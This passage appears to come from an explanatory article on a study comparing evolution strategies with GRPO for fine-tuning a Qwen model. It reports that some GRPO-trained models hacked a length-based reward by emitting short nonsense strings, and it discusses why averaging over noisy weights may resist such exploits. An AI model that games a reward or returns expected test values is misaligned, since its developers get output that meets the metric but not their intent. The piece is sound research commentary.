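No language model proposes the noise, so it is a blind edit. The method can also optimize well. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best reinforcement learning variant reached 57.5% with the same number of evaluations.

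To study reward hacking, Qiu and colleagues trained the same original Qwen model to give short answers. The reward was minus the difference in length between the response and the shortest correct answer, so the response's content didn't affect it. For the training question "3 + 5", any single character received the maximum reward. The table shows averages over four runs, with standard deviations for the divergence. It omits models that hacked the reward, and the last column shows where this happened.

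| Method | Weight of KL penalty | Reward | KL from original model | Hacking observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.86 ± 0.61 | yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.35 ± 0.87 | yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.59 ± 0.81 | no |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.38 ± 1.19 | no |
| Evolution strategies, less noise | none | 0.889 | 0.27 ± 0.10 | no |
| Evolution strategies, more noise | none | 0.919 | 0.81 ± 0.21 | no |

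Some GRPO models trained with little or no penalty produced short strings of nonsense symbols. A stronger penalty stopped this, as expected for an exploit that the original model almost never writes. Evolution strategies reached similar rewards with no penalty and no observed hacking, and stayed closer to the original model. The results also count against a strong version of the on-policy argument, because GRPO without a penalty trains on its own samples, yet its models that didn't hack still moved three times as far from the original as those from the lower-noise version of evolution strategies, and earned slightly lower rewards.

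Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. GRPO samples each token at random during training, so it has many chances to find a symbol that happens to raise the reward. Their evolution strategies always take the most likely token and explore only by changing the weights. They also argue that evolution strategies optimize reward across a whole neighbourhood of models. If an exploit works only at precise weight settings, most of the noisy copies around it will score badly.

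Suppose every noisy copy near an honest solution scores 0.9. Near an exploit, 30% of copies score 1 and the rest, which the noise has broken, score 0.5. The averages are 0.9 and 0.65, so the method favors the honest solution even though the exploit has the higher peak score. If the exploit scored 5 instead of 1, its average would be 1.85 and the method would favor the exploit. Averaging therefore protects against exploits that are both fragile and only modestly rewarding.

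Exploits may not be fragile in this sense. When the noise is small, evolution strategies estimate the same gradient of expected reward that reinforcement learning does, so any difference must come from the size of the noise or from the decoding. A behaviour such as padding answers or returning an expected test value could survive small changes to the weights as well as a legitimate behaviour does. Whether a behaviour is a hack depends on what the developer wanted, so it can't be determined from the weights alone.

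The experiment also used only two training questions and eight test questions. The GRPO averages are hard to interpret because they leave out the hacked models, which may also be why GRPO appears to stay closer to the original model without a penalty than with one. The divergences are calculated per token, so they aren't comparable with divergences for whole outputs.

The rewards also leave room for further optimization. A reward of 1 means no length error and 0 means an error of 2,000 characters, so if the scale is linear, 0.889 means that responses missed the ideal length by 222 characters on average. Stronger optimization pressure might still have produced nonsense. Qiu and colleagues tested one exploit, to which the original model assigned a very low probability, and did not try evolution strategies on exploits made of ordinary text or working code.
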